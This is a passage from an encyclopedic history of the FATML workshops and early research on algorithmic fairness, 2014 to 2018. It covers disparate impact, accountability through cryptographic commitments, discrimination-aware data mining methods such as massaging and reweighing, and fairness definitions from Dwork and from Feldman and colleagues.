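# The FATML workshops and the beginnings of the AI fairness community, 2014 to 2018

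## The first workshop and its three aims

FATML, short for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, was a series of workshops that ran from December 2014 to July 2018. In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from past examples instead of a person writing it by hand. By 2014 lenders, employers, police forces and advertisers were using such rules to make decisions about people, and the workshops brought computer scientists together with lawyers, social scientists and policy specialists who worried about the results. The series led to a separate conference, FAT*, which first met in February 2018 (the asterisk stands for any field, not only machine learning). After its 2020 meeting, FAT* changed its name to the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAccT.

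Suppose a bank has records of ten thousand past loans, each listing facts about the borrower, such as income, postcode and years in the same job, and whether the borrower repaid. These records are the training data. A learning algorithm searches them for patterns and produces a classifier, a program that sorts new applicants into classes, here "grant the loan" and "refuse it". US law forbids lenders to base that decision on race, sex or religion, so these are called protected attributes. Even if the bank deletes race from every record, the classifier may still refuse black applicants more often than white applicants of the same means, because postcode is closely related to race in a segregated city. Postcode is then a proxy, a permitted attribute that carries information about a protected one.

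### How the workshop came about

Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, who organised the first workshop, had come to this problem from different directions. Barocas, then at Princeton University, was working on its legal implications with the lawyer Andrew Selbst. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), first posted that August, disputed the claim that data mining removes human bias from decisions. It argued that records preserve the effects of past prejudiced decisions and can also reflect the biases of society at large, so a "useful" pattern in the data may be nothing more than an old pattern of exclusion. This can happen without anyone intending it. In US law, a rule has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on a protected group. In a piece also titled *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who blogs as mathbabe,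 told her readers that, in short, existing anti-discrimination law was not equipped for such cases.

Hardt, a researcher at IBM's Almaden laboratory, wrote about the technical side for a general audience. His essay *How big data is unfair* (Hardt, 2014), which he announced on his blog on 27 September, set out to refute the belief that an algorithm is fair by default because it consists of equations. He argued that deleting race does not help much, since any sufficiently rich set of attributes encodes race several times over, and people want machine learning to find attributes that are not explicitly there. He also saw no principled way to tell when a correlation with race becomes worrisome. Barocas (2019) made the same point five years later in the slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, which add that there is also no self-evident way to decide when an attribute is relevant enough to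 justify using it despite the correlation.

Hardt's other main argument is that a classifier will tend to make worse predictions about minorities even if the data contain no prejudice, because classifiers generally improve with more examples and there are by definition fewer examples of any minority. The overall error rate can hide this. If a program that sorts names into "real" and "fake" is right about every majority name and wrong about half the names of a minority that makes up a tenth of users, its overall error is only 5 per cent. The pattern may also reverse between groups. A rare name is a typical sign of a fake profile among white Americans, while in some ethnic groups most real names are rare. Hardt considered training a separate classifier for each group and found two obstacles. The developer would have to use the protected attribute, which many people find objectionable in itself,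 and learning a combination of several simple rules is in general much harder computationally than learning one.

He cited the Barocas and Selbst draft in the essay as excellent work, and ended by announcing the workshop. He also pointed to a government report that gave the organisers a reason to hold it. In January 2014 President Obama had asked his counsellor John Podesta to lead a 90-day review of "big data", meaning data sets too large, varied or fast-moving for older methods of analysis. Podesta and his colleagues published their findings in May, in the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014). Much of it concerns privacy, but they also warned that data analysis could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in housing, credit and employment. They worried that companies were computing many new scores from purchases and social media posts, and that Americans had no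 legal right to see or correct these as they did with credit scores. People affected by the new scores often had no meaningful way to identify a harm or hold anyone accountable for it. The officials wanted closer monitoring of algorithms that decide eligibility, even where nobody meant to discriminate. *White House Publishes Report on "Big Data and Future of Privacy"* (2014), by the privacy group EPIC, lists "expand technical expertise to stop discrimination" among the report's six main recommendations.

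The first FATML workshop was a one-day meeting in Montreal on Friday 12 December 2014, attached to Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences. Hardt and Barocas (2014) announced it under the title *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. An earlier version of the announcement, printed in the conference's workshop book (NIPS, 2014), opens by proposing a workshop "on fairness in machine learning" and mentions accountability and transparency only later. In both versions, the organisers presented these concerns as constraints on the use of machine learning and as problems that researchers might solve by computation, and they posed four research questions.

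Hardt and Barocas asked how a classifier could stay highly accurate while losing its discriminatory biases, and what a meaningful formal definition of fairness would look like. A bank that discards postcodes may predict repayment less well, and it needs to know what it has gained in fairness. They also asked for classifiers that are "expressive yet easily interpretable". A loan officer can read a rule with three conditions but not one that weighs thousands of attributes, though the longer rule will often capture more of the pattern. They asked whether a classifier remains accurate once the public can see the signal it relies on. If applicants learn that the bank favours people with a landline, they can get one, and having a landline then no longer helps the bank predict repayment. Finally, they wanted practical ways to audit existing classifiers for compliance with a policy.

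### Transparency

O'Neil sat on the closing panel and described each talk in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), except the first two, which she missed because her flights were cancelled. She had left her job in 2011 to study these questions, and as far as she knew nobody else was studying them then, though data-mining researchers had been publishing on discrimination since 2008. At the workshop she heard Michael Tschantz speak about Google's advertising.

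Google's Ad Settings page shows users some of what the company has inferred about them and lets them edit it. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) tested whether users could rely on that page. They wrote a program, AdFisher, that simulates separate users by opening fresh copies of a web browser, with no history or cookies, and records the ads each one receives. In May 2014 they ran 1,000 simulated users in batches of ten. In each batch, AdFisher set the gender on the Ad Settings page to female for a random half and to male for the others. All the simulated users visited the same 100 employment websites and then collected ads from the *Times of India* website. Because the settings were assigned at random, a systematic difference in the ads had to come from the setting.

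The researchers trained a classifier on the ads shown to 900 users, without specifying in advance what differences it should look for, and then had it infer the gender setting of the other 100 from their ads. It was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. To rule out luck, they reshuffled the labels a million times and checked how often a random labelling did as well. This gave a p-value (the probability of so good a score if the setting made no difference) below 0.00005. The ads that most strongly marked a user as male came from a career coaching service and promised executive jobs at "$200k+". Google showed them 1,852 times to users set as male and 318 times to users set as female.

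The difference in May was highly statistically significant, but it came almost entirely from two ads for one service. When the team repeated the experiment in July, those ads appeared only 48 times. All 48 went to male users, which fits the earlier pattern, but the overall difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Two variants of the experiment run that month were also inconclusive. O'Neil recorded a discussion of this issue in Montreal. Google changes its system constantly and advertisers' budgets come and go, so the same experiment might turn out differently an hour later. Datta and colleagues claimed only to have found an instance of discrimination, not to know how common it was among real users.

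The researchers also could not say who had caused the difference. They controlled what the browsers did and saw which ads came back, but could not see what happened in between. The coaching service might have asked for male users, or targeted a trait correlated with gender to get around Google's rules. Google might have chosen the audience itself. A program at either company, set to maximise clicks, might also have learned that men were more likely to click, without anyone deciding to target them. The researchers noted that Google and the advertiser each had enough information to audit the other, but that outsiders did not have enough to audit either.

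Their result on transparency was firmer. Five hundred simulated users visited websites about substance abuse while a control group sat idle. Afterwards the Ad Settings page listed no interests for any of them, yet the visiting group saw 3,309 ads for one rehabilitation centre, 16 per cent of all the ads it was shown, and the control group saw none. The result held up in July, on a second newspaper's site, and after a further change to the design. The likely mechanism is remarketing, in which an advertiser shows ads to people who have visited its site, since the centre's own site was among the pages visited. Whatever the mechanism, the Ad Settings page did not show users the data behind these ads, although it was meant to.

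Foster Provost, a computer scientist at New York University, addressed a narrower kind of transparency, explaining why a program classified a particular person as it did. On the closing panel, as O'Neil remembered it, he described an algorithm that explains single decisions of a model too large and messy to read. His example was a model that predicted from people's Facebook "likes" whether they were gay. The algorithm listed the likes that had contributed most to the prediction for a given person, in order of importance. The person could examine and perhaps dispute this short list, although the model as a whole remained obscure. O'Neil wondered what would happen with someone who had hardly any likes. A reader of her blog answered that most models would fall back on something near the population average, leaving little about the individual to explain.

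### Accountability

Even an applicant who can read the bank's whole rule has no way of knowing that the bank used it in her case. Joshua Kroll and Edward Felten of Princeton addressed this doubt in their joint talk. They later worked the proposal out at length with five co-authors, among them Barocas and two other speakers from that day, David Robinson and Harlan Yu. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, rely on two cryptographic tools. A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope: a short string of bytes, computed from a file, that reveals nothing about the file but fits no other. A zero-knowledge proof allows someone to show that a statement about secret data is true without disclosing the data. Applied to the bank, the scheme would run like this:

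1. Before deciding any cases, the bank computes a commitment to its rule and publishes it somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. From then on it cannot swap the rule for another without detection.
2. For each applicant the bank publishes a commitment to the data it used and a commitment to the decision it reached.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed decision.
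4. Anyone can check the proof. Since the proofs for all applicants refer to the same sealed rule, they show that the bank treated everybody by one rule, and the public learns neither the rule nor anyone's finances.
5. If an applicant goes to court, the judge can order the bank to open the envelopes and can compare the contents with what the bank published. A bank that cannot open them has given itself away.

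This secures what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the decision maker announced a set of rules and applied them consistently in each case. They argue that publishing a program's source code achieves less than people expect. Experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do, and in machine learning the code contains only the learning method, while the rule that decides cases is learned from data. Publication can also do harm, for instance by teaching tax cheats how to avoid an audit.

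A bad rule passes the test as easily as a good one, however. A bank that refuses everyone from certain postcodes can prove publicly that it applied the same rule to all of them. Kroll and colleagues wrote that consistent application does not make a practice good policy. Their method can be extended some way, for example to prove that a credit score would have stayed the same had the applicant's gender been different. But that catches only a rule that uses gender directly. A rule that works through proxies would pass, because changing only the gender entry would not change the score. The proposal is best suited to cases where people already accept the rule but distrust the official who applies it, as in Kroll and colleagues' own worked example, the lottery by which the US State Department allots diversity visas.

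### Fairness and the social scientists

Sorelle Friedler addressed whether the rule itself is fair in her talk on detecting and removing disparate impact in data. Hanna Wallach, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, approached fairness through the way researchers work, discussing data, questions, models and findings in turn. In *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, a Microsoft Research post about the talk, she said that computer scientists were enthusiastic about the size of their data sets and urged them to look instead at the smaller data sets within them, for which "average-case statistical patterns may not hold". This is close to Hardt's point about minorities and averages, but Wallach proposed a different remedy. She wanted machine learning specialists to work in partnership with social scientists, whose job is to ask what data about people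 can and cannot support.

Wallach also distinguished between models that predict, explain and explore, and thought it important not to confuse them. A model that predicts well who will repay a loan, for example, may not explain why people default. O'Neil liked the scheme but doubted that real models fall neatly into one category. She also had a more practical objection to the partnership. Social scientists had a long history at companies such as Bell Labs and Microsoft but almost none in finance, so nobody could count on one being present when a bank used a model. Wallach kept to her view and again argued for an interdisciplinary approach in *Computational Social Science ≠ Computer Science + Social Data* (2018), using the example of a study of university hiring that looks for a hierarchy reflecting social inequality.

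The rest of the day was mostly about policy. Robinson and Yu described their work with civil rights groups in Washington, and the discussion turned to how to explain the subject to legislators. Participants settled on collecting stories of people who had been treated unfairly because of a model, since stories got a response in congressional hearings. Panellists argued about whether credit scoring models should be open source and who would benefit if they were. This brought participants back to the organisers' question about signals that stop working once everybody can see them.

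### The principles of 2016

Two years later the FATML website carried a text aimed at the people who build such systems. Its thirteen authors included Barocas and Friedler, and most of them worked at universities. Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues (2016), in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, start from the premise that a human being is always ultimately responsible, so that "the algorithm did it" is no excuse. They name five principles:

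- Responsibility: provide a way for people to seek redress, and name a person inside the organisation who must put problems right in good time.
- Explainability: be able to explain decisions, and the data behind them, to those affected in non-technical terms.
- Accuracy: identify and log the sources of error and uncertainty.
- Auditability: let outsiders probe and criticise the system's behaviour.
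- Fairness: make sure that decisions do not have discriminatory or unjust impacts across groups such as races or sexes.

The workshop's title names fairness, accountability and transparency as three aims, but this list makes accountability the overall heading and places fairness and a form of transparency under it.

The authors wanted developers to turn the principles into a social impact statement, revisit it at the design stage, before launch and after launch, and publish it when the system goes live. They suggested that developers check a random sample of their data by hand and publish the error rate, plan how to retire the system, and give outsiders an interface for sending it test queries. They also suggested terms of service that allow researchers to run automated public audits. Datta and colleagues had done similar work on Google without such permission. Under the fairness principle,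 the authors asked for error rates broken down by group and by type of error.

*Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* openly leaves some terms "purposefully under-specified", so that the principles apply broadly and developers can interpret them in context. It also omits privacy and experiments on human beings, on the grounds that others had covered both well. The vagueness matters most for fairness. A developer who follows the advice and finds that her classifier wrongly refuses one group more often than another gets no guidance on how large a gap is unjust, or which type of error matters more. The document also doesn't provide for anyone to check that a statement is honest. It has stayed in circulation. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI reproduces its opening and lists no use cases, though that may only mean that nobody has submitted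 one. To repair an unfair classifier, the document recommends "a fairness-aware data mining algorithm", a kind of program that researchers had been building for years before the Montreal workshop.

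## Research on discrimination in data mining before 2014

The research behind that recommendation started at the University of Pisa. Data mining is the automatic search of large data sets for patterns, and many people saw it as a threat to fair treatment. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, defined when a rule found this way is discriminatory. Two years later, in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, they turned the definition into a tool for investigators. They explained that a bank's records may show no overall difference between men and women even though older women can hardly ever get a car loan. An analyst can test for such a pattern with ordinary statistics only if she already suspects it, so the Pisa program searches combinations of characteristics such as sex, age and loan type for her.

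### Finding discrimination in past decisions

The method works on classification rules, which have the form "if an applicant has these characteristics, the bank puts her in this class". The confidence of a rule is the share of people with the characteristics who did end up in the class. In an invented example, the rule "lives in New York, therefore bad credit" has a confidence of 25 per cent. For "black and lives in New York, therefore bad credit" it is 75 per cent. Dividing 75 by 25 gives what Ruggieri and colleagues call the extended lift, here 3:

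extended lift = confidence(A, B → C) / confidence(B → C)

A is the protected group, B is the context (New York) and C is the decision. A can combine several characteristics, because a group may face discrimination that none of those characteristics would attract alone. The paper illustrates this with the superstition that a black cat crossing your path brings bad luck, although nobody thinks that cats, the color black or crossing a path is unlucky on its own.

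The analyst also sets a threshold, α. A rule whose extended lift reaches α is "α-discriminatory", and a rule below it is "α-protective". With α at 3, the New York example barely counts as discriminatory. Ruggieri and colleagues meant α to mark the boundary between lawful and unlawful treatment, but their method includes no way to choose its value.

Discrimination is direct when a rule mentions the protected group, and indirect when the rule does not mention the group but imposes the same burden on it. The standard case of indirect discrimination is redlining, named after the red lines that lenders once drew on maps around minority neighbourhoods. Suppose a bank's records do not include race, but show that the bank classed 25 per cent of New Yorkers as bad credit and 95 per cent of the people in one neighbourhood. Suppose the census also shows that 80 per cent of that neighbourhood is black.

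Take 100 of its residents. The bank classed 95 as bad and 5 as good. Even if all 5 were among the 80 black residents, the bank must have classed the other 75 as bad. The confidence of the rule for black residents is therefore at least 75 out of 80, or about 94 per cent:

(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.9375

Dividing this by the city's 0.25 gives an extended lift of at least 3.75. The analyst gets this figure without knowing any applicant's race, though she has to assume that the census share also holds among the people in the bank's records. The comparison is with the whole city, so the result does not show that white people in the same neighbourhood fared any better. To extend the result to black New Yorkers in general, the analyst would also need to know what share of them live in the neighbourhood.

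The neighbourhood is a proxy for race here, so deleting the race column changes none of the bank's refusals. It mainly makes discrimination harder to investigate, because the investigator now has to get data on race from the census instead of the bank's records.

Ruggieri and colleagues tried the method on the German credit data, a public dataset of 1,000 bank customers classed as having good or bad credit. Researchers still commonly used this dataset a decade later, according to *Fairness Definitions Explained* (2018). The groups they chose to protect included women who were not single, people over 52 and foreign workers. Among customers with no known savings, 27 per cent of the non-single women had bad credit, against 17.8 per cent of everyone, an extended lift of 1.52. Among customers who wanted to buy a used car, every non-single woman over 52 had bad credit, and the lift was 6.06. The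 lift reached 9 among people with large savings who had been in their jobs for one to four years. Only 2 of these 18 people had bad credit, and both were over 52.

The two most striking results are thus based on three people and two people, respectively. The program had generated 1.45 million rules about protected groups from 1,000 records, and 20 million once it accepted rules supported by only three customers. With so many rules, some will show a high lift by chance. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) added tests of statistical significance, which courts customarily expect.

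A ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. In one group of used-car buyers, 84.6 per cent of the non-single women had good credit, compared with 96.3 per cent of the whole group, a lift of 0.88, which seems mild. For bad credit, the figures were 15.4 and 3.7 per cent, a lift of more than 4. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore recommended that yes-or-no decisions be tested with a stricter check that covers both outcomes.

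They used this check to test the indirect method. They hid the protected groups and tried to recover the discriminatory rules from background knowledge, as in the census example. With the most detailed background knowledge, they recovered 390 rules with a lift of at least 4. When each piece of background knowledge could combine no more than three characteristics, the highest lift they found was 2.45, for two rules. They had taken all this knowledge from the credit data, and an outside investigator would have far less.

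### Preventing it in new decisions

A classifier trained on discriminatory records will keep discriminating, even after someone has found the problem. Toon Calders, then at Eindhoven University of Technology, worked on this with several colleagues. In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, Calders and Verwer (2010) looked for classifiers whose decisions are independent of the protected attribute. They measured discrimination as the acceptance rate of the favoured group minus that of the other group. Unlike the ratio of the two rates, this difference has the same size whether one counts acceptances or refusals.

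Calders and Verwer worked with US census records, where the task is to predict who has a high income. About 30 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women do, a gap of 0.19. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) report in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* that when Calders and Verwer trained a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each attribute as a separate piece of evidence, the gap in its predictions grew to 0.34. Without the sex column it was 0.28, still wider than in the data. Kamishima and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of learning algorithms to discard rare patterns, in this case women with high incomes. Calders and Verwer's best remedy was to model men and women separately and then adjust the balance between them until the gap was close to zero.

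Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, modified the training data to reduce discrimination in the resulting classifier. They first tested the effect of deleting the protected attribute from four data sets. On Dutch census data, this cut the gap between groups in a classifier's predictions from 34.9 to 17.9 percentage points, but on US census data the gap went from 16.5 to 16.7.

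Their worked example has ten job applicants. The employer accepted four of the five men and two of the five women, a gap of 40 percentage points. One way to remove the gap is to change some of the labels in the data, which they call massaging. A program trained on the data ranks the applicants by how likely they seem to be accepted. The highest-ranked refused woman is then relabelled "accepted" and the lowest-ranked accepted man "refused", so that both groups have three acceptances out of five. Choosing borderline cases limits the loss of accuracy.

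Reweighing leaves the labels alone and makes some applicants count for more than others. Each applicant with sex s and outcome c gets the weight

W(s, c) = P(s) × P(c) / P(s, c)

The weight given to each accepted woman is the share of applicants who would be accepted women if sex and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Half the applicants are women and 60 per cent of all applicants were accepted, so the expected share is 30 per cent. The actual share is only 20 per cent, so each accepted woman counts one and a half times.

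| Applicants | Number | Expected share | Actual share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Women, refused | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Men, refused | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 |

After weighting, each sex has the equivalent of three acceptances and two refusals.

Either way, accuracy falls. Relabelling changed two labels out of ten, so a classifier that reproduced the new labels perfectly would be wrong about 20 per cent of the old ones. Kamiran and Calders proved that a perfect classifier must lose accuracy in proportion to the gap removed. Real classifiers make many uncertain predictions, and changing those lowers accuracy less. On the US census data, a variant that duplicates or drops borderline records cut the gap from 16.5 to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell only from 86.1 to 84.3 per cent.

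Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy against the original labels, so if those labels came from prejudiced decisions, a classifier that corrected them would score lower. They conceded that insisting on accuracy is debatable in that case, but saw no neutral way to guess which labels were wrong. The measure of discrimination is also flawed because it treats the whole gap as unfair. Kamishima and colleagues cite later work by Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders on cases where part of the gap has an acceptable explanation, for example when women apply to more competitive university programmes than men.

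Kamishima and colleagues changed the learning algorithm, which ordinarily looks for the rule that best fits the training data. They added a penalty that grows with the mutual information between the prediction and a person's sex, which measures how much one can infer about sex from the prediction. A number, η, sets the weight of the penalty. On US census data, ordinary training gave 85.1 per cent accuracy and a gap of 0.19 between men and women in predictions of high income. With η at 15, accuracy fell to 80.1 per cent and the gap to 0.05. With η at 30, they fell to 76.9 per cent and 0.01. The last result is poor, because about 76 per cent of the people in the data have low incomes, so a program that predicted "low" for everybody would be almost as accurate and have no gap.

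Calders and Verwer's method did better in the same test, leaving practically no gap between the groups at 81.3 per cent accuracy. Kamishima and colleagues acknowledged this, but objected that the method raises everyone in the disadvantaged group equally, whether or not they could repay a loan. They also preferred the word "fairness" to "discrimination", partly because "discrimination" often means classification in data mining. The toolkit AIF360 still includes both reweighing and the penalty.

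### Lawyers and computer scientists

Lawyers were involved early on. Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues (2011) set out a research programme for the field in *Big data mining, fairness and privacy*, and five of the twelve authors worked at law faculties or institutes for law and technology. Their ten questions include how to measure fairness, how an authority could check software that its maker calls fair, and what remedies citizens have if they suspect discrimination. They also ask whether treating people worse because they are a higher risk counts as discrimination, and whether that is a legal or an ethical question. Much of this resembles the FATML call of 2014. The main difference is that the paper also covers privacy, which it treats with discrimination as "two sides of the same coin". An investigator needs sensitive data to find discrimination, and people will hand it over only if it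 is safe.

Calders and Indrė Žliobaitė organised the International Workshop on Discrimination and Privacy-Aware Data Mining in Brussels on 10 December 2012, at the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining (ICDM). The announcement, which Weinstein (2012) forwarded to a privacy mailing list, invited policy makers and legal consultants as well as researchers. The programme (ICDM, 2012) filled one morning and included a study of gender discrimination in project funding by Ruggieri and two colleagues, and a test of discrimination-aware methods with users by Bettina Berendt and Sören Preibusch. The invited speaker, Mireille Hildebrandt, was a legal scholar who had helped write the roadmap. In 2013 Bart Custers, Calders, Bart Schermer and Tal Zarsky, who had also helped write the roadmap, edited a book on discrimination and privacy in data mining.

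This group met the circle around the FATML organisers in Lille in 2015, at the second FATML workshop. The programme from ICML (2015), the machine learning conference that hosted the workshop, opens with Nick Diakopoulos on accountability in journalism. Invited speakers from discrimination-aware data mining filled the rest of the morning: Sara Hajian, Ruggieri, and Toshihiro Kamishima with Kazuto Fukuchi. Hajian and Ruggieri both spoke about privacy as well as discrimination. Žliobaitė gave one of the contributed papers. Mykola Pechenizkiy of Eindhoven, who had written with Kamiran and Calders, joined Friedler and Wallach on the closing panel.

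### Who came first

Ruggieri and colleagues claimed to be the first to look for discrimination by data mining, and Kamiran and Calders traced discrimination-aware classification to their own earlier papers. These claims are compatible because the first is about finding discrimination and the second is about preventing it. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) more cautiously calls the Pisa paper of 2008 apparently one of the first in its area. The concern is older than either group's work. Ruggieri and colleagues credit Chris Clifton with warning, in a 2003 conference tutorial, that classifiers could discriminate by race in home loans. According to *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017), the field borrowed tests of discrimination from statistics and definitions of fairness from sociology and law.

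Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, went back much further, to educational and employment testing. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, Americans began to ask whether entrance tests discriminated against black applicants. In 1966 Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed that a test is biased if it consistently predicts results that are too high or too low for members of a group. She compared scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, with later grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. The grades themselves may have been biased, the same problem Kamiran and Calders had with their labels.

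Others soon proposed different criteria. Thorndike wanted a test to select people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. In 1971 Darlington proved that this conflicts with Cleary's criterion unless the test predicts perfectly or success is unrelated to group. He also mentioned a "starkly simple" alternative, no correlation between group and score. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, this is the same as a gap of zero on the measure Calders and Verwer published in 2010. In 1973 Cole proposed that, among people who would succeed, a test should pass the same share of every group. Linn described the reverse, that among people who pass, the same share of every group should go on to succeed. Machine learning researchers published both definitions again in 2016 and 2017.

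Interest in defining test fairness collapsed after 1976. Nobody had found a criterion that everyone could accept, and several researchers had concluded that the choice depended on values that statistics could not settle. The US Employment Service ranked test-takers only against others of their own ethnic group from 1981 until Congress banned the practice in 1991. Because of a similar legal risk, Kamiran and Calders designed their classifiers to use the protected attribute in training but not when deciding about a person.

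Hutchinson and Mitchell are right about the measures, since several are mathematically identical to ones used in testing. The case that data-mining researchers took them from testing is weaker. Kamishima and colleagues cite none of the testing literature, and Hutchinson and Mitchell say that much of it had been overlooked. Cleary and her successors also compared groups they had named in advance, whereas the Pisa program searched millions of combinations for groups nobody had thought of. Hutchinson and Mitchell date the modern research from 2011, although the Pisa paper appeared three years earlier. FATML came after this early research, and its mix of lawyers and computer scientists had a precedent in Brussels.

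The European researchers still have their own meeting, the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, which focuses on Europe's legal framework. The fourth workshop took place in Eindhoven from 30 June to 2 July 2025, and Pechenizkiy co-edited *Proceedings of Fourth European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness* (Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, 2025). One paper is about what will happen to the idea of equality when standards bodies turn it into technical specifications under the EU's AI Act. Another covers fairness and privacy, which the roadmap also paired, and reports that the usual tests underestimate how much fairness-aware models leak about the people in their training data, especially members of sensitive groups.

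## Definitions of fairness in the early papers

Calders and his co-authors considered a classifier fair if it accepted the same share of each group, a requirement known as statistical parity or demographic parity. Hardt had criticised it three years before he helped to start FATML, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), written with Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft Research and three others. The paper describes several ways to satisfy parity while treating individuals badly. A firm can interview enough minority candidates but choose weak ones, then use their failure as a reason to stop. A recruiter can also treat people unfairly without meaning to. Suppose the most talented students go into engineering in one community and into finance in another. A recruiter who looks for finance graduates everywhere may hire equal shares of both communities and still miss the best people in the first.

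### Similar treatment for similar people

Dwork and colleagues proposed that people who are similar with respect to a task should get similar treatment:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is a number from 0 to 1 for how much they differ in ways that matter to the task. M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. The main example was a tracking company that sorted website visitors into 66 groups. Capital One used these groups to decide which credit card to show each visitor. If two visitors differ by 0.1 in creditworthiness and one has a 70 per cent chance of seeing the better card, the other's chance must lie between 60 and 80 per cent. The definition needs probabilities because a fixed cut-off gives people just above it a 100 per cent chance and people just below it none, however alike they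 are. Within these limits the company can pursue its own profit, and a computer can find the most profitable rule efficiently.

The similarity rule does not guarantee parity. Dwork and colleagues proved that the gap in outcomes between two groups can be as large as the distance between the groups, measured by how far the members of one would have to move for it to match the other. If the rule measures similarity by credit score and most of a minority has low scores, a lender may show nearly all of them its worse offer. A hostile lender could even make that offer insulting to drive them away, and lose few other customers. For such cases, Dwork and colleagues suggested requiring parity and relaxing the similarity rule between the groups, which they called "fair affirmative action".

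The main objection is that somebody has to supply d, the measure of similarity. Dwork and colleagues called this one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and hoped that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would propose a measure and keep it open to public debate. Most of the moral disagreement is about d. If credit scores understate how reliably black borrowers repay, decisions that repeat the error will count as fair under a measure built on those scores. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that what counts as similar changes from one context to the next. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) points to a proposal by Christina Ilvento to rely on a human arbiter, but the arbiter would have to make the same judgement.

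*Fairness Through Awareness* was older than FATML and influenced the workshops through the researchers who cited it, including the next two groups.

### The four-fifths rule

Friedler's talk at the first workshop, on work with Carlos Scheidegger, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and others, started from the law. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, published at a data-mining conference the following year, go back to a Supreme Court case of 1971. The Court stopped the Duke Power Company from hiring on the basis of intelligence tests and school diplomas, which were closely related to race. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission later adopted a rule of thumb, the four-fifths or 80 per cent rule. In Feldman and colleagues' version, a selection has disparate impact if

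Pr(selected | minority) / Pr(selected | majority) ≤ 0.8

An employer that hires 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.6 and fails. Failing does not by itself make the hiring illegal, since the employer can defend it as a business necessity.

Feldman and colleagues wanted to test the data without seeing the employer's program. They reasoned that a program cannot disadvantage women if nothing in its data reveals who is a woman. They trained a second program to predict sex from the other attributes, then averaged its error rates for women and men. Random guessing gives an average of 50 per cent.

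To see how this relates to the four-fifths rule, suppose someone guesses that everyone the employer hired is a man and everyone it refused is a woman. The guess is wrong for 30 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men, or 40 per cent on average. If β is the share of women hired, a ratio of 0.8 or less means that the employer hired at least 1.25β of the men, so the average error of this guess is at most

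(β + 1 − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8

With β at 30 per cent, the threshold is 46.25 per cent. The employer's decisions came from the applicants' attributes, so a good enough program can predict sex from those attributes at least as well as the guess does. If the best possible program has an error above the threshold, no rule that uses these attributes and hires 30 per cent of the women can fail the four-fifths test. In practice an investigator can try only the programs available, and a better one may find a pattern that they missed. This prediction test is also weak when β is small, because the threshold approaches 50 per cent.

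If the data fail, Feldman and colleagues repair them by ranking people within their own group. In their invented example, women average 550 on a college entrance test with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. After the repair, nobody can infer a person's sex from the scores, but the order within each sex is unchanged. An analyst can also choose a partial repair, which moves the scores only part of the way toward their repaired values.

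The loss of accuracy varied a great deal between data sets. On US census records, a full repair by sex reduced accuracy, averaged over people with high and low incomes, from about 74 to 72 per cent. On the German credit data, a repair by age reduced it from about 72 to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

Cathy O'Neil, reporting on the talk for mathbabe, imagined a mathematics department that wants 40 per cent of its graduate students to be women. It would rank men and women separately and make offers from the top of each list. She called this "essentially affirmative action" and supported it because women are systematically undervalued and she thought it was the simplest remedy.

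US law may not allow this kind of repair. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their disparate impact, and the Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the candidates who had done well. Feldman and colleagues acknowledged that any repair has to deal with this circularity. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) makes a broader legal objection, that computer scientists model an ideal version of disparate impact and ignore how courts have narrowed it. Since 1989, for instance, an employee has had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, and a ratio alone is not enough to identify it.

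### A limit on covariance

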